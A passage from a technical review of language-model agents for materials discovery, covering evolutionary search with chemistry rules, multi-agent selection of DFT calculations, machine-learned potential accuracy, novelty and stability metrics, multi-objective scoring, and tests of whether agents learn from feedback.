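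The chemistry rules replace the random mutations in an ordinary evolutionary search. One rule is to swap each element for another from the same group of the periodic table. Another is to keep a structure type, such as perovskite, and change the elements. A third allows swaps only between elements with the same charge, which would have ruled out LLMatDesign's change from copper to zinc. But the rules are only text in the prompt, so the model can apply them badly.

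To score a candidate on several properties, code calculates a margin Φ for each limit. For a property f with a lower limit l, the margin is

Φ = (f − l) / max(|l|, 1), cut off at −1 and 1,

and for an upper limit the subtraction is reversed. The total score is a weighted sum of the margins, with equal weights in the experiments. A candidate counts as a success only if every margin is at least zero.

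Suppose one candidate has a band gap of 3.0 eV and a formation energy of −1.5 eV per atom. Its margins are 0.2 and 0.5, for a total of 0.7. Another candidate has a band gap of 5.0 eV and a formation energy of −0.8 eV per atom, so its margins are 1.0 and −0.2. Its total is higher, at 0.8, but it goes into the failure memory because its formation energy breaks the limit, and a high band-gap margin cannot offset that.

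The population consists of five "islands", each with its own memories of successes and failures, so that one successful family of compounds does not take over the search. Code chooses an island with a probability proportional to exp(s/τ), where s is the island's mean score and τ starts at 0.1. At first, an island whose mean score is 0.1 higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

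```
fill each island's memories with a few known crystals
repeat until the budget runs out:
    island   = choose one, favouring high mean scores
    examples = top entries from its success and failure memories
    rules    = 6 of the 14 chemistry rules, at random
    for each crystal the model proposes from these:
        properties = database values if known, else surrogate predictions
        if every limit is met: add it to the success memory
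        else:                  add it to the failure memory
return the successes
```

*LLEMA* compares this search with three alternatives on 14 tasks. The first is direct prompting, in which the same model (GPT-4o-mini) proposes crystals without any feedback. The second is a version of LLMatDesign adapted to handle several properties. The third, shown in the last column, is the best of four specialised crystal generators, which are neural networks trained to produce crystals. The figures are hit rates, the percentage of candidates that met every limit according to the evaluator.

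| Task | *LLEMA* | Direct prompting | LLMatDesign | Best crystal generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-band-gap semiconductors | 33.6 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| Acoustic substrates | 59.9 | 10.3 | 47.6 | 26.3 |
| High-k dielectrics | 20.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Solid-state electrolytes | 46.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| Piezoelectric energy harvesters | 63.5 | 10.3 | 32.2 | 42.2 |
| Transparent conductors | 39.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
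| Insulating dielectrics | 17.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Photovoltaic absorbers | 22.9 | 24.6 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Hard coatings | 17.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Hard, stiff ceramics | 31.0 | 14.3 | 19.0 | 15.3 |
| Aerospace materials | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.3 |
| Acousto-optic hybrids | 26.3 | 8.6 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
| Low-density structures | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Non-toxic perovskite oxides | 19.4 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

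The evolutionary search had the highest hit rate on 11 of the 14 tasks, and on nine with a different model, Mistral Small 3.2. Direct prompting beat it on photovoltaic absorbers and low-density structures.

Many hits were also unlikely to be stable. In the energy-harvester task, 63.5% of candidates met the limits, but only 3.2% were valid and within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull. The comparison with crystal generators is also weaker than it looks because, for example, it used the general-purpose version of MatterGen, which does not target the task's properties. The generators produced about ten times as many samples, but producing more samples does not raise the percentage that meet the limits.

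### Which parts of the search helped

The ablations, which remove parts of a system to see what each contributes, used four tasks, 250 iterations and limits loosened by 20%. "Known" is the share of candidates already in the Materials Project.

| Version | Hit rate | Stable | Known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 4.4% | 1.8% | 95.3% |
| With memory and feedback | 15.1% | 20.1% | 58.3% |
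| With islands, mutation and crossover | 29.8% | 21.5% | 25.3% |
| Full system, with chemistry rules | 30.2% | 27.6% | 16.6% |

Memory more than tripled the hit rate, and the evolutionary search then nearly doubled it. The chemistry rules barely changed the hit rate, but they produced more stable candidates and fewer known ones. Without surrogates, the evaluator could only look up compounds in the database, so new compounds received no useful score and the hit rate on the semiconductor task fell from 25–30% to below 5%.

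The evidence for using five islands is less certain. On the semiconductor task, *LLEMA* reports a hit rate of 18.6% with one island, 33.6% with five and 24.5% with ten, supposedly after 250 iterations with looser limits. But the five-island figures are identical to the main results on all four tasks tested. The main semiconductor search reached only about 27% after 250 iterations and took nearly 1,000 to reach 33%. The five-island runs may therefore have been longer than the others, which would explain much of their lead.

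As a final check, the developers used DFT to recalculate 150 candidates that the surrogates had accepted, and 144 still met the limits. This is good evidence that most of the accepted candidates were not surrogate errors by the standard of DFT, but it cannot show how many good candidates the surrogates rejected.

### Several agents choosing one calculation

When each evaluation is a slow DFT calculation, it may be worth using more language-model calls to choose which one to run. Rothfarb, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Large Language Model Reasoning for Autonomous Functional Materials Discovery* with a system called MASTER. The main task was to choose a metal atom to place on a copper surface so that carbon monoxide would bind to it with an energy in a given range. MASTER had 28 metals to choose from, and three to five of them were correct for each of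 the four ranges.

MASTER can set up its own DFT calculations, but for this comparison code returned stored DFT results. That made it cheap to run each setting 100 times. All the agents used GPT-5, in one of four arrangements:

- **Single agent:** one agent picks the next metal.
- **Peer review:** two identical agents each propose a metal, and a third chooses between the proposals.
- **Triage-ranking:** one agent draws up a shortlist, typically of four metals, and another ranks them and picks one.
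- **Triage-forms:** an additional agent fills in a form about each shortlisted metal before the final choice.

Peer review was no better than a single agent. The two proposers agreed about 60% of the time, and their disagreements were mostly random, so the third agent got little useful information from them. Triage-ranking did better, saving up to 2.14 evaluations on average, and triage-forms did slightly worse than triage-ranking.

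Every arrangement in these comparisons tests one metal per round, but the multi-agent versions use more language-model calls. Part of the gain may also come from the instructions. Rothfarb and colleagues found that a single agent made a better first choice, before any results had come in, when told to list and rank all the metals. When GPT-5 was set to reason at length, splitting the work between agents added little further improvement. In a second task, with metal atoms held in nitrogen-doped carbon, other arrangements sometimes matched or beat triage-ranking.

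The agents clearly beat random choice, but the headline figure of up to 90% fewer tries seems to compare how long each method took until every run had succeeded. A random search for any one of three correct metals among 28 can take 26 tries, but the average is only (28 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 7.25. For the weakest-binding range, the single agent averaged 2.6 tries at the highest reasoning setting, about 64% fewer than the random average.

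In such comparisons, a model's bias can look like skill if the right answers happen to be among the candidates it favours. As a control, Rothfarb and colleagues told an agent to choose at random, without using any chemistry, but it kept favouring heavy metals such as iridium and osmium. These bind carbon monoxide strongly, so the agent beat every other arrangement on the strongest-binding range. On the weakest-binding range, it did worse than a real random-number generator.

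Larger groups of agents may still help on harder problems. Choi and Jung (2026) report in *Scaling LLM Agents for Materials Design through Hierarchical Collective Reasoning* that their hierarchy of agents outperformed both a single agent and independent generation with the same model. The comparison with independent generation matters because a group can do better simply by making more proposals.

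### Small edits and new structures

When an agent makes a small edit, the new candidate starts from something plausible, and any change in score can be attributed to that edit. The disadvantage is that the search stays close to its starting point. LLMatDesign never redesigns the arrangement of atoms, and PerovAgent's ligands inherited features from their parents whether or not those features helped.

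Combining two parent crystals allows larger changes. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) tested MatLLMSearch, in which the model receives two low-energy crystals and proposes five new ones by changing one parent or combining both. Code ranks parents and offspring together and keeps the best 200. This search produced valid and nearly stable crystals more often than two specialised generators, CDVAE and DiffCSP.

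Keeping only the best candidates can reduce diversity, however. If one family of crystals scores well, its members fill the population, and combining two similar parents gives another similar crystal. *Generative Discovery of Magnetic Insulators under Competing Physical Constraints* (2026) describes how MatLLMSearch adds variety with an optional second pool of reference crystals.

The selection rule can also keep the candidates diverse. In *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025), the language model writes only chemical formulas, DiffCSP arranges the atoms, and MatterSim relaxes the structure. Code then keeps the Pareto front, as Cha and colleagues did for binding and ease of synthesis. A candidate is on the Pareto front if no other candidate is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A crystal that is excellent on one objective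 and mediocre on the rest can therefore survive, whereas a summed score tends to favour crystals that do moderately well on all of them.

An optimiser can also make the small edits to candidates that a language model proposes. *S1-MatAgent* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to recommend five-metal alloys as catalysts for producing hydrogen, based on 1,231 papers. An optimiser then used the gradients of a machine-learned interatomic potential (MLIP) to find changes in composition that would raise the predicted activity. Across 400 alloys, the average activity score improved from −21.12 to −15.28.

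The group made and tested five of the alloys, and the best needed only 18.6 millivolts of extra voltage to drive the reaction at a standard current. The search had concentrated on nickel combined with other metals that appear often in the literature. This made the 20 million possible combinations manageable, but it also made an unusual catalyst harder to find.

### What the model remembers

An agent can read the complete history of a short campaign. LLMatDesign made at most 50 edits, and MASTER had only 28 metals to test. In a longer campaign, the history becomes too long to read in full, so the scaffold has to select from it or summarise it, as PerovAgent's Blackboard does.

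*LLEMA*'s searches ran for up to about 1,000 iterations, but each prompt shows only a couple of earlier candidates and averages 563 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). This keeps calls cheap and lets the islands develop separately. Because the prompt leaves out most of the earlier candidates, code has to catch any repeats. MASTER lists the metals already tested in the prompt and also uses code to reject duplicates.

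*Accelerated Inorganic Materials Design with Generative AI Agents* (2025) gives the model two kinds of memory. The short-term memory holds recent compositions and the feedback on them, which should help prevent immediate repetition. The long-term memory holds successful compositions and the reasoning that led to them. This could pass on useful ideas, but a composition can succeed even if the reasoning behind it was wrong. If the model is given only the successes, it cannot check that reasoning against failures.

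Most of these memories store candidates, so the model has to infer what each change did. *TRACE* (2026) instead records the parent, the edit and the resulting child. Suppose replacing sulphur with selenium lowered the band gap in three crystals. A memory of candidates would contain six crystals and their band gaps, possibly mixed with many others, whereas a memory of edits would contain the same change three times with its effect each time, which is much easier to use. However, the model may apply the pattern to a crystal in which the change has a different effect.

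### Known materials presented as discoveries

Language models are trained on text about many existing materials, so a model asked for a stable insulator can name a known one, which is a reasonable answer but not a discovery. The hit rates in *LLEMA* can include known materials, and when the language model worked alone, 95.3% of its candidates were already in the Materials Project.

Feedback can reinforce the tendency to propose known compounds, because a known compound with the right properties scores well, enters the success memory, and becomes an example for the next round. With memory and feedback but no evolutionary search, more than half of the candidates were known. In the full system, the share of known compounds on the acoustic-substrate task fell from about 83% at the start to 10% after 250 iterations and about 3% by the end.

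Even a candidate missing from the database may not be new. *LLEMA* lists Hf₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₂, a mixed oxide of hafnium and zirconium, among its discovered candidates. Researchers had already studied this family of oxides as insulators, and *LLEMA* cites their work as evidence that the proposal is realistic. The two metals in a mixed oxide can share the same positions in the crystal, so a search for an exact match among ordered crystals could miss such a material.

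Close variants of known materials can also be mistaken for new ones. Replacing one element in a well-known perovskite can produce a formula that no database contains, although a chemist would consider the change routine. Researchers who claim novelty should therefore search the literature as well as a database, and report how much the candidate differs from the most similar known material.

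## How automated evaluators score a candidate

Before a proposed material reaches a laboratory, it usually goes through a series of checks, starting with the fastest. The fast checks remove most of the bad candidates, so the slow ones are needed only for the rest. Few campaigns run the whole series. PerovAgent relied on an MLIP, and its designers used DFT for only three ligands. *LLEMA* used DFT but no laboratory tests.

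| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Errors it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and charge | A text description of the candidate | Pass or fail | A sensible-looking crystal that would decompose |
| Duplicates | The structure and a list of known ones | Match or no match | A known material that the list lacks |
| MLIP relaxation | Starting positions of the atoms | A settled structure and its energy | Errors inherited from the DFT training data |
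| Property prediction | A structure or formula | A predicted value | Large errors on materials unlike the training data |
| DFT | A structure | Energy and electronic properties | Errors in the approximation, and whether anyone can make the material |
| Synthesis | A recipe | A sample or a failure | Whether the material or only the recipe was at fault |
| Measurement | A sample | A signal, such as an X-ray pattern | Impurities that give no signal |

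### Format, charge and duplicates

The first checks establish whether a structure makes basic sense. *LeMat-GenBench* (Betala, Gleason and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for programs that generate crystals, rejects any crystal with an unreadable file, an implausible density, or two atoms less than 0.7 ångströms apart. It also requires the charges to balance. A rule like this would probably have excluded LLMatDesign's unbalanced CdZn₂SiSe₄.

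Charge rules can also reject good candidates. An existing checker called SMACT accepted only 82.7% of a sample from LeMat-Bulk, a database of about 5 million crystals. It assumes fixed charges for each element, which works badly for alloys and for compounds where one element has several charges. Betala and colleagues' more flexible rule accepted 94.3%. A false rejection is hard to notice because the candidate never receives a score.

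Passing these checks is weak evidence of stability. Betala and colleagues also tested crystals made by placing random, charge-balanced combinations of elements into known structure types. They found that 97% were valid, but only 0.1% were stable.

Next, code checks whether the candidate matches an earlier proposal or a known material. It usually compares crystals of the same composition and tries to overlay one on the other within a set tolerance. The code treats different crystals as the same if the tolerance is too loose, and counts slightly distorted copies as new if the tolerance is too tight.

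### Energy above hull

The stability check depends on energy above hull. Suppose the elements A and B both have an energy of 0, and the compound AB has an energy of −0.40 eV per atom. The agent proposes a crystal of A₃B. Its four atoms could instead separate into AB (two atoms) and pure A (the other two), and the energy of that mixture is

(2 × −0.40 + 2 × 0) / 4 = −0.20 eV per atom.

The hull at A₃B is therefore at −0.20. If the candidate's true energy is −0.15, it lies 0.05 eV per atom above the hull and would tend to decompose into AB and A.

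Suppose an MLIP predicts the candidate's energy with an error of −0.06. The prediction is −0.21, which is 0.01 below the hull, so the program records an unstable crystal as stable. With an error of +0.06, the predicted energy would be 0.11 above the hull, and a search with a cut-off of 0.1 would discard the candidate.

The hull can also be wrong if the database is missing a compound. Without AB, the hull at A₃B would be at 0, and the candidate would look stable by a wide margin even if its energy were calculated perfectly. If someone later added a compound A₂B at −0.30 to the database, A₃B could separate into A₂B and A. The hull at A₃B would fall to (3 × −0.30 + 0) / 4 = −0.225, and the candidate would be 0.075 above it.

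Because small errors matter so much near the hull, a probability is more informative than a yes or no. *CrystalJev* (2026) calculates one with the formula

P(stable) = Φ((b − κs² − t) / s),

where t is the predicted distance above the hull, b is the model's average error, s is the spread of its errors, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The κ term accounts for how quickly candidates become more common as the distance above the hull increases. In the A₃B example, t is −0.01. With no average error, a spread of 0.03 and κ set to zero, the probability is Φ(0.33), or about 63%. A positive κ lowers it further, because a candidate predicted to lie near the hull is then more likely to have come from the larger number above it.

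Even an exact energy above hull describes stability only at absolute zero, whereas people make and use materials at higher temperatures. Many searches accept candidates up to 0.1 eV per atom above the hull, since some real materials lie in that range. Betala and colleagues warn that such a structure may not even be at a local minimum of energy, in which case a small displacement of its atoms would turn it into a different structure.

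### How accurate the potentials are

Matbench Discovery is the standard test of MLIPs for this job. Each model must relax about 257,000 crystals, made by swapping elements in known structures, and predict their energies. According to *CrystalJev*, only 15.5% of the distinct crystals lie on or below the hull, so a model that called them all stable would be right less than one time in six.

The main score combines two measures. Precision is the share of crystals called stable that really are, and recall is the share of stable crystals that the model finds. Their harmonic mean is the F1 score:

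F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The benchmark's combined score also includes the accuracy of the relaxed structure and of the predicted thermal conductivity, as *FACTO* (2026) describes. A model can do well on one measure and less well on another. De Breuck, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials*, report an F1 of 0.910 for a version of their own model, Tuga-FF, but only average accuracy on thermal conductivity. An agent searching for materials that conduct heat well would need a different potential from one searching only for stable crystals.

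Matbench Discovery's DFT settings match those used for much of the models' training data. In *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?*, Hart and Pursley (2026) instead compared 14 MLIPs with AFLOW, a DFT database that none of them had trained on. Their 1.45 million crystals were mostly ordered alloys of two or three elements. They counted a crystal as stable if it lay within 0.025 eV per atom of the hull. The last row shows the scores for a second DFT database, Alexandria, evaluated as if it were a model.

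| Source of the energies | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| eqV2 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| eSEN | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| UMA | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| MACE-MPA | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| MatterSim-5M | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| CHGNet | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Alexandria (DFT) | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The six models differ mostly in precision. All of them find the large majority of stable alloys, but more than two thirds of the alloys that CHGNet labels stable are not, compared with 38% for MatterSim-5M. PerovAgent also used a MatterSim potential, but for ligands on a perovskite surface, where its error rate could be quite different.

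The best models agree with AFLOW about as well as Alexandria does, which is impressive. However, the test was easier than an agent's search in one respect, because every relaxation started from a structure that AFLOW had already relaxed. This starting point particularly favoured eqV2, which barely moved the atoms. When Hart and Pursley scored every model at AFLOW's exact positions, eqV2's lead over eSEN in average energy error shrank from about 7 millielectronvolts (meV, thousandths of an eV) per atom to 0.4.

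For a fair comparison, the energies of the candidate and the hull should also come from the same method. Many searches predict the candidate's energy with an MLIP and compare it with a hull built from DFT, so any systematic difference between the two methods looks like stability or instability. When the same method is used for both, errors that affect the candidate and its competitors alike mostly cancel out. Betala and colleagues found that using UMA for both raised its F1 from 0.67 to 0.83 for crystals within 0.01 eV per atom of the hull.

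### Unfamiliar structures

Agents are supposed to propose materials that no one has calculated before, so the models that score them must also be accurate on unfamiliar crystals. For each model, Hart and Pursley separated the crystals that appeared in its training data from those that did not. The eight models trained mainly on OMat24, a set of 118 million calculated structures, had average errors of 16 to 29 meV per atom on familiar crystals and 5 to 12 meV per atom higher on new ones. For CHGNet, which was trained on a much smaller set, the error was 78 meV per atom higher on new crystals. Within 100 meV of the hull, where a search would look for its best candidates, errors were only 0.5 to 3 meV higher on new crystals than on familiar ones.

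This is good evidence that the newer potentials do more than memorise. But for most of the "new" crystals, the training data included the same composition with a different arrangement of atoms. Hart and Pursley say it is almost impossible to build a truly unfamiliar test from databases this large. The models also had trouble with finer distinctions, such as identifying which of several structures with the same composition had the lowest energy. The best model was right only 59% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing.

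Unfamiliar conditions can increase a potential's errors much more than unfamiliar compositions. De Breuck and colleagues tested five published potentials under pressure. At 25 gigapascals, about 250,000 times atmospheric pressure, their errors were all between 56 and 68 meV per atom. At 150 gigapascals, they ranged from 381 to 4,976 meV per atom. TensorNet was the most accurate at normal pressure among the four potentials trained only on the standard dataset, but the worst of all five at 150 gigapascals, where its simulated crystals collapsed, giving a volume error of 31%. Tuga-FF, whose training data included compressed crystals, had an error of just 21 meV.

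Surfaces can also be a problem. Most potentials calculate an atom's energy from its near neighbours. Nasir, Kavak and colleagues (2026), in *Materials Informatics Across the Length Scales*, describe a slab of zinc oxide whose top zinc atoms have the same neighbours whether the slab ends in oxygen or hydrogen, even though the electric charge is distributed differently. A strictly local model gives those atoms the same energy in both cases.

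Predicted properties need their own tests too. CHGNet consistently predicted shear moduli, which measure a crystal's resistance to changes of shape, at about half their DFT values. A constant factor like this preserves the ranking, but a search with a fixed minimum would reject good candidates. MACE-MPA was accurate for most crystals but predicted a shear modulus of −12,719 gigapascals for one compound, NiB₁₂. A range check, like PerovAgent's −6 eV limit, would catch that value but would miss a wrong value that looked plausible.

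### Errors in the DFT reference

DFT calculations of the same crystal also disagree, even with the same basic approximation, because researchers choose different settings. For a typical alloy, Hart and Pursley found differences of 6 to 8 meV per atom between AFLOW and two other databases. The averages were higher, at 16 to 30 meV, because a few crystals differed by far more. The A₃B candidate in the example was 50 meV above the hull, so a second DFT calculation would usually agree that it was unstable. If it had been 5 meV above, whether it was judged stable could easily have depended on the database.

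Hart and Pursley then looked for crystals on which eight potentials agreed closely with each other but not with AFLOW. After correcting for constant offsets between elements, they found 10,861. Alexandria contained 3,794 of these crystals and agreed with the potentials on 3,151 (83%). Most of the apparent model failures they could check were therefore errors in AFLOW.

In the other 643 cases, the two DFT databases agreed and the potentials were all wrong. Many of those crystals contained heavy metals such as platinum and iridium. Averaging several potentials, as Betala and colleagues do with three, reduces random errors but not shared ones. An agent that accepted a candidate because its potentials agreed would make the same mistake.

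Hart and Pursley also confirmed 426 errors in Alexandria. In 362 of them, AFLOW had found a magnetic state that Alexandria had missed. A calculation that misses the magnetic state gives the crystal too high an energy. If that crystal is the candidate, the search may discard a good material. If it is a competing phase, the hull is too high and other candidates look more stable than they are.

### Stable, unique and new

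Researchers often combine three tests into one figure, the share of candidates that are stable, unique and novel. A candidate is stable if its energy above hull is zero or less or, under a looser threshold, no more than 0.1 eV per atom. It is unique if it does not repeat another candidate in the same batch, and novel if it is absent from a reference database.

Betala and colleagues took 2,500 crystals from each of several generators, plus two sets made without a neural network. The random set is the one described earlier, but its makers had also filtered it for stability with CHGNet. For the substitution set, other researchers had replaced elements in stable compounds and kept only the results that DFT calculations showed to be stable. The last column gives the share of crystals that are unique, novel and between 0 and 0.1 eV per atom above the hull. All figures are percentages of the full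 set.

| Source of the crystals | Novel | On or below the hull | Up to 0.1 eV above | Also unique and novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatterGen | 70.5 | 0.5 | 36.0 | 15.8 |
| PLaID++ | 24.2 | 6.4 | 67.6 | 7.8 |
| DiffCSP | 66.2 | 1.1 | 32.2 | 9.3 |
| Random elements, filtered | 94.5 | 0.1 | 15.8 | 14.1 |
| Element substitution | 1.4 | 7.5 | 78.9 | 1.2 |

The sources with the most stable crystals produced the fewest new ones. PLaID++, which had been trained to favour stability, repeatedly generated crystals with familiar chemistry. The random set came close to MatterGen in the last column, so even a crude generator can score well on this measure if a fast evaluator filters its output. On the strict test, at most 0.9% of any generator's crystals were stable, unique and novel.

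These figures depend heavily on whether the crystals are relaxed before scoring. Betala and colleagues normally score crystals as submitted, without relaxing them. When they used UMA to relax the output of another generator, ADiT, its share of stable crystals rose from 0.1% to 17.6%. ADiT had often placed the atoms nearly right, and a short relaxation corrected their positions.

The reference database matters just as much, because it determines both the hull and what counts as known. Switching from MP-20, a small set drawn from the Materials Project, to LeMat-Bulk reduced MatterGen's measured novelty from 83.1% to 70.5% and PLaID++'s measured stability from 27.2% to 6.4%. De Breuck and colleagues saw the same effect without any generator: 21.5% of the crystals in their test set were stable against a hull based on the Materials Project, but only 12.5% were stable against one based on the larger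 Alexandria database. About four in ten of the crystals that appeared stable against the first hull were unstable against the second, because Alexandria contains competing materials that the smaller database lacks.

If the database is small enough, the novelty test can't distinguish between generators. *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database* (2026) compared nine sets of crystals with the Materials Project and found no match for 97.9% to 100% of each set, including a set made by random enumeration. A larger database makes the test stricter, but many of its entries are crystals that have only been calculated, so a candidate can fail the test even if nobody has made it in a laboratory.

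Novelty also comes in degrees. *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (2025) found that more than 90% of the crystals from three generators were new, but at most 8.2% of any generator's crystals had a new structure type. The other new crystals were known structures with different elements. *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials* (2026) tested whether element substitution could have produced the same crystals as generative models. It classed 81% to 92% of the models' valid, nearly stable crystals as either copies of training data or reproducible by substitution.

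In a closed loop, code also needs to check each candidate against the campaign's own record. *Let CSP Be Your ANCHOR* (2026) points out that a fixed database does not record what a continuing search has already found. Without the additional check, a crystal proposed in round 3 would still count as novel in round 40.

### Several properties, one decision

Most applications need more than stability. A solid battery electrolyte, for example, also has to conduct ions well. Suppose an agent has three candidates, P, Q and R, and the evaluator predicts their conductivity in millisiemens per centimetre (mS/cm) and their energy above hull.

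A weighted sum puts both properties on a common scale and adds them:

score = w × (conductivity / 10) + (1 − w) × (1 − energy above hull / 0.10)

The weight w sets how much conductivity counts. Hard limits, like those in *LLEMA*, instead exclude any candidate that fails one of them. Here the limits are a conductivity of at least 4 mS/cm and an energy above hull of at most 0.06 eV per atom.

| Candidate | Conductivity (mS/cm) | Energy above hull (eV per atom) | Score, w = 0.5 | Score, w = 0.3 | Meets both limits |
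|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.44 | No |
| Q | 5 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |
| R | 1 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.73 | No |

P scores highest with equal weights, and R scores highest with more weight on stability. With hard limits, only Q passes. Q scores 0.50 whatever the weights, and at least one of the others always scores higher, so a researcher who needs a reasonable compromise could run a weighted search for months and never see Q ranked first.

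All three candidates are on the Pareto front. P has the best conductivity and R the best stability, while Q is more stable than P and more conductive than R. The front keeps good options that a weighted sum would hide, but someone still has to choose among them. It also tends to grow as researchers add objectives, since each new one gives a candidate another way to outperform the others.

Hard limits are easy to understand and suit real requirements, but they are sensitive to small errors. If Q's predicted energy above hull were 0.02 eV higher, Q would fail and no candidate would pass. Hard limits are safer when the program also records how far each candidate is from the limit and sends close cases to a better evaluator.

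Choosing weights involves judgements about value as well as chemistry. *Sustainable Materials Discovery in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Mannan, Myers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a search that also considers carbon emissions, energy use and recyclability. These have different units, and different people would rank them differently. Some benefits also depend on a threshold. If recycling plants need a material to be 90% recyclable, improving it from 60% to 80% may achieve nothing, although a weighted sum would reward it. Mannan and colleagues add that current crystal-generating systems leave out environmental effects, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero.

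The choice of weights can also affect how generators compare. *Continuous SUN (Stable, Unique, and Novel) Metric for Generative Modeling* (2025) replaced the pass-or-fail stability test with a graded score. As the weight on stability increased, most generators kept their positions in the ranking, but CDVAE fell.

### Thirty films scored by X-ray diffraction

A laboratory measurement avoids the errors of DFT and MLIPs but still has to be turned into a score. *A closed-loop AI framework for hypothesis-driven and interpretable materials design* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this was done for two-dimensional perovskites, in which sheets of lead iodide alternate with layers of organic cations (positively charged molecules). The researchers wanted films that combined five different cations in equal amounts. Such a mixture often separates into several crystal phases, which can make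 the film less stable and less useful in a device.

There were 42 cations to choose from, which gives 850,668 possible combinations of five. People made and measured every film, in five rounds of six. The first six combinations were random. For each later round, GPT-4o read the earlier results and proposed six more combinations, with a rationale for each.

The score was a proxy for phase purity, based on the two tallest peaks in the film's X-ray diffraction pattern:

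phase purity = 1 − (height of second-tallest peak / height of tallest peak)

If the tallest peak has a height of 1,000 and the second 100, the purity is 90%. The researchers read the peaks by hand, because one phase can produce several peaks and software might have mistaken one of them for an impurity.

This proxy has some gaps. A film with one impurity peak of height 100 gets the same score as a film with five such peaks. A non-crystalline impurity may give no clear peak. A score of 100% also does not prove that all five cations entered the crystal in equal amounts. The example prompt that Ji and colleagues published also inverts the ratio, dividing the tallest peak by the second-tallest. GPT-4o also received the measured purities, so the mistake may have done no harm, but it is easy to overlook because the loop keeps running.

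The best of the six random films had a purity of 90.4%, and the third best had 59.5%. In each of the four rounds guided by GPT-4o, the best film was above 98%. The third best improved over those rounds and reached 98% in the last one. Later proposals were also more similar to earlier ones, so part of the improvement probably came from varying combinations that had already worked.

One film from the last round went into a solar cell as a thin layer on top of an ordinary perovskite. The best cell converted 25.59% of the light's energy into electricity and kept about 99% of its initial efficiency after 1,100 hours of continuous light. This showed that the material was usable in a real device, which few campaigns have done. But the efficiency is a measurement of the whole cell, so it does not show how much this layer contributed or whether a less pure layer would have done worse.

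A loop of people and a language model found several films with high measured purity in 24 attempts. Without a matched comparison, the study cannot show that GPT-4o found them faster than random choice or Bayesian optimisation would have. None of the six random films reached 98%, but at the usual 95% confidence level this rules out only random success rates above about 39%. The guided rounds produced at least six films at or above 98%, or 25% of the 24 attempts, which is below that limit. The true random rate may be far lower than 39%, in which case GPT-4o helped a great deal, but six random films are too few to establish this.

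The results for the 24 films also exclude some failures. Some of GPT-4o's first suggestions did not dissolve in the solvent, so the researchers told it about the problem and asked for replacements. This was a sensible use of laboratory time, but it means the results cover only the proposals that people could turn into films.

Ji and colleagues also derived two design rules from the 30 films. They suggest choosing cations with similar molecular weights but varied hydrogen-bonding groups. To find them, they calculated 15 properties of each cation and tested whether the average or the variation of each property affected purity. With about 30 tests at a threshold of 0.05, one or two would pass by chance. A standard correction for that many tests would lower the threshold to about 0.0017 (0.05/30), and the p-values behind the two rules, 0.011 and 0.0072, are both above it. The researchers did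 not make new films to test the rules, so the rules are still hypotheses.

A matched version of the experiment would give GPT-4o, a Bayesian optimiser and a random-number generator the same six starting films and 24 further attempts each. An insoluble combination would count as an attempt for all three. People read the peaks by hand, so they should not know which method chose each film.

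## Whether agents learn from the scores they receive

Ji and colleagues' best perovskite films improved after GPT-4o started choosing the cations, but this does not show that GPT-4o learned from the earlier films. It might have chosen equally good cations without seeing any of their scores, because its training data covered a great deal of chemistry.

An agent can succeed through prior knowledge from the language model's training or through feedback, the scores it receives during the campaign. If the model doesn't use the feedback, a closed loop has little advantage over choosing one large batch of candidates at the start. Such an agent will also struggle with unfamiliar materials, where prior knowledge is least reliable.

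### Shuffling and hiding the scores

Suppose an agent has tested candidates A, B and C, which scored 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. In a shuffled-score test, researchers show the agent the same three numbers attached to the wrong candidates. In a hidden-score test, they list A, B and C as already tested but leave out the numbers. If the agent does as well in these tests as it does with the real scores, it was not benefiting from them.

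Shuffling the scores is a harsher test than hiding them, because false scores can mislead an agent that relies on them. A fall in performance under shuffling may therefore overstate how much real scores help. If performance does not fall, however, shuffling provides stronger evidence than hiding that the agent does not use the scores.

Both tests keep the list of tested candidates, which helps the agent avoid repeats even without the scores. *LLEMA*'s memory ablation removed both the list and the scores, so it cannot show which of them helped.

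Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt. *ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by giving the model each prompt twice. For example, if choices differ 30% of the time between real and swapped scores, but 20% of the time between identical prompts, the swap accounts for only 10 of the 30 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues also moved intact records, each with its correct score, to new places in the history. An agent that favours the first record would then change its choice. They tested GPT-6 Astra on choosing among four ways of sampling data for a classifier. Swapping the scores changed its decisions, but moving intact records did not. A current model can therefore match scores to options, at least with four options and 24 past results, which is much easier than searching through thousands of candidates.

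### Gaussian processes and expected improvement

An agent can respond to scores and still use them badly, so researchers compare it with a statistical method designed to learn from scores, usually a Gaussian process. This method assumes that similar candidates have similar scores. For each untested candidate, it predicts a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures the uncertainty of the prediction. The standard deviation is small for candidates similar to those already tested and large for candidates unlike them.

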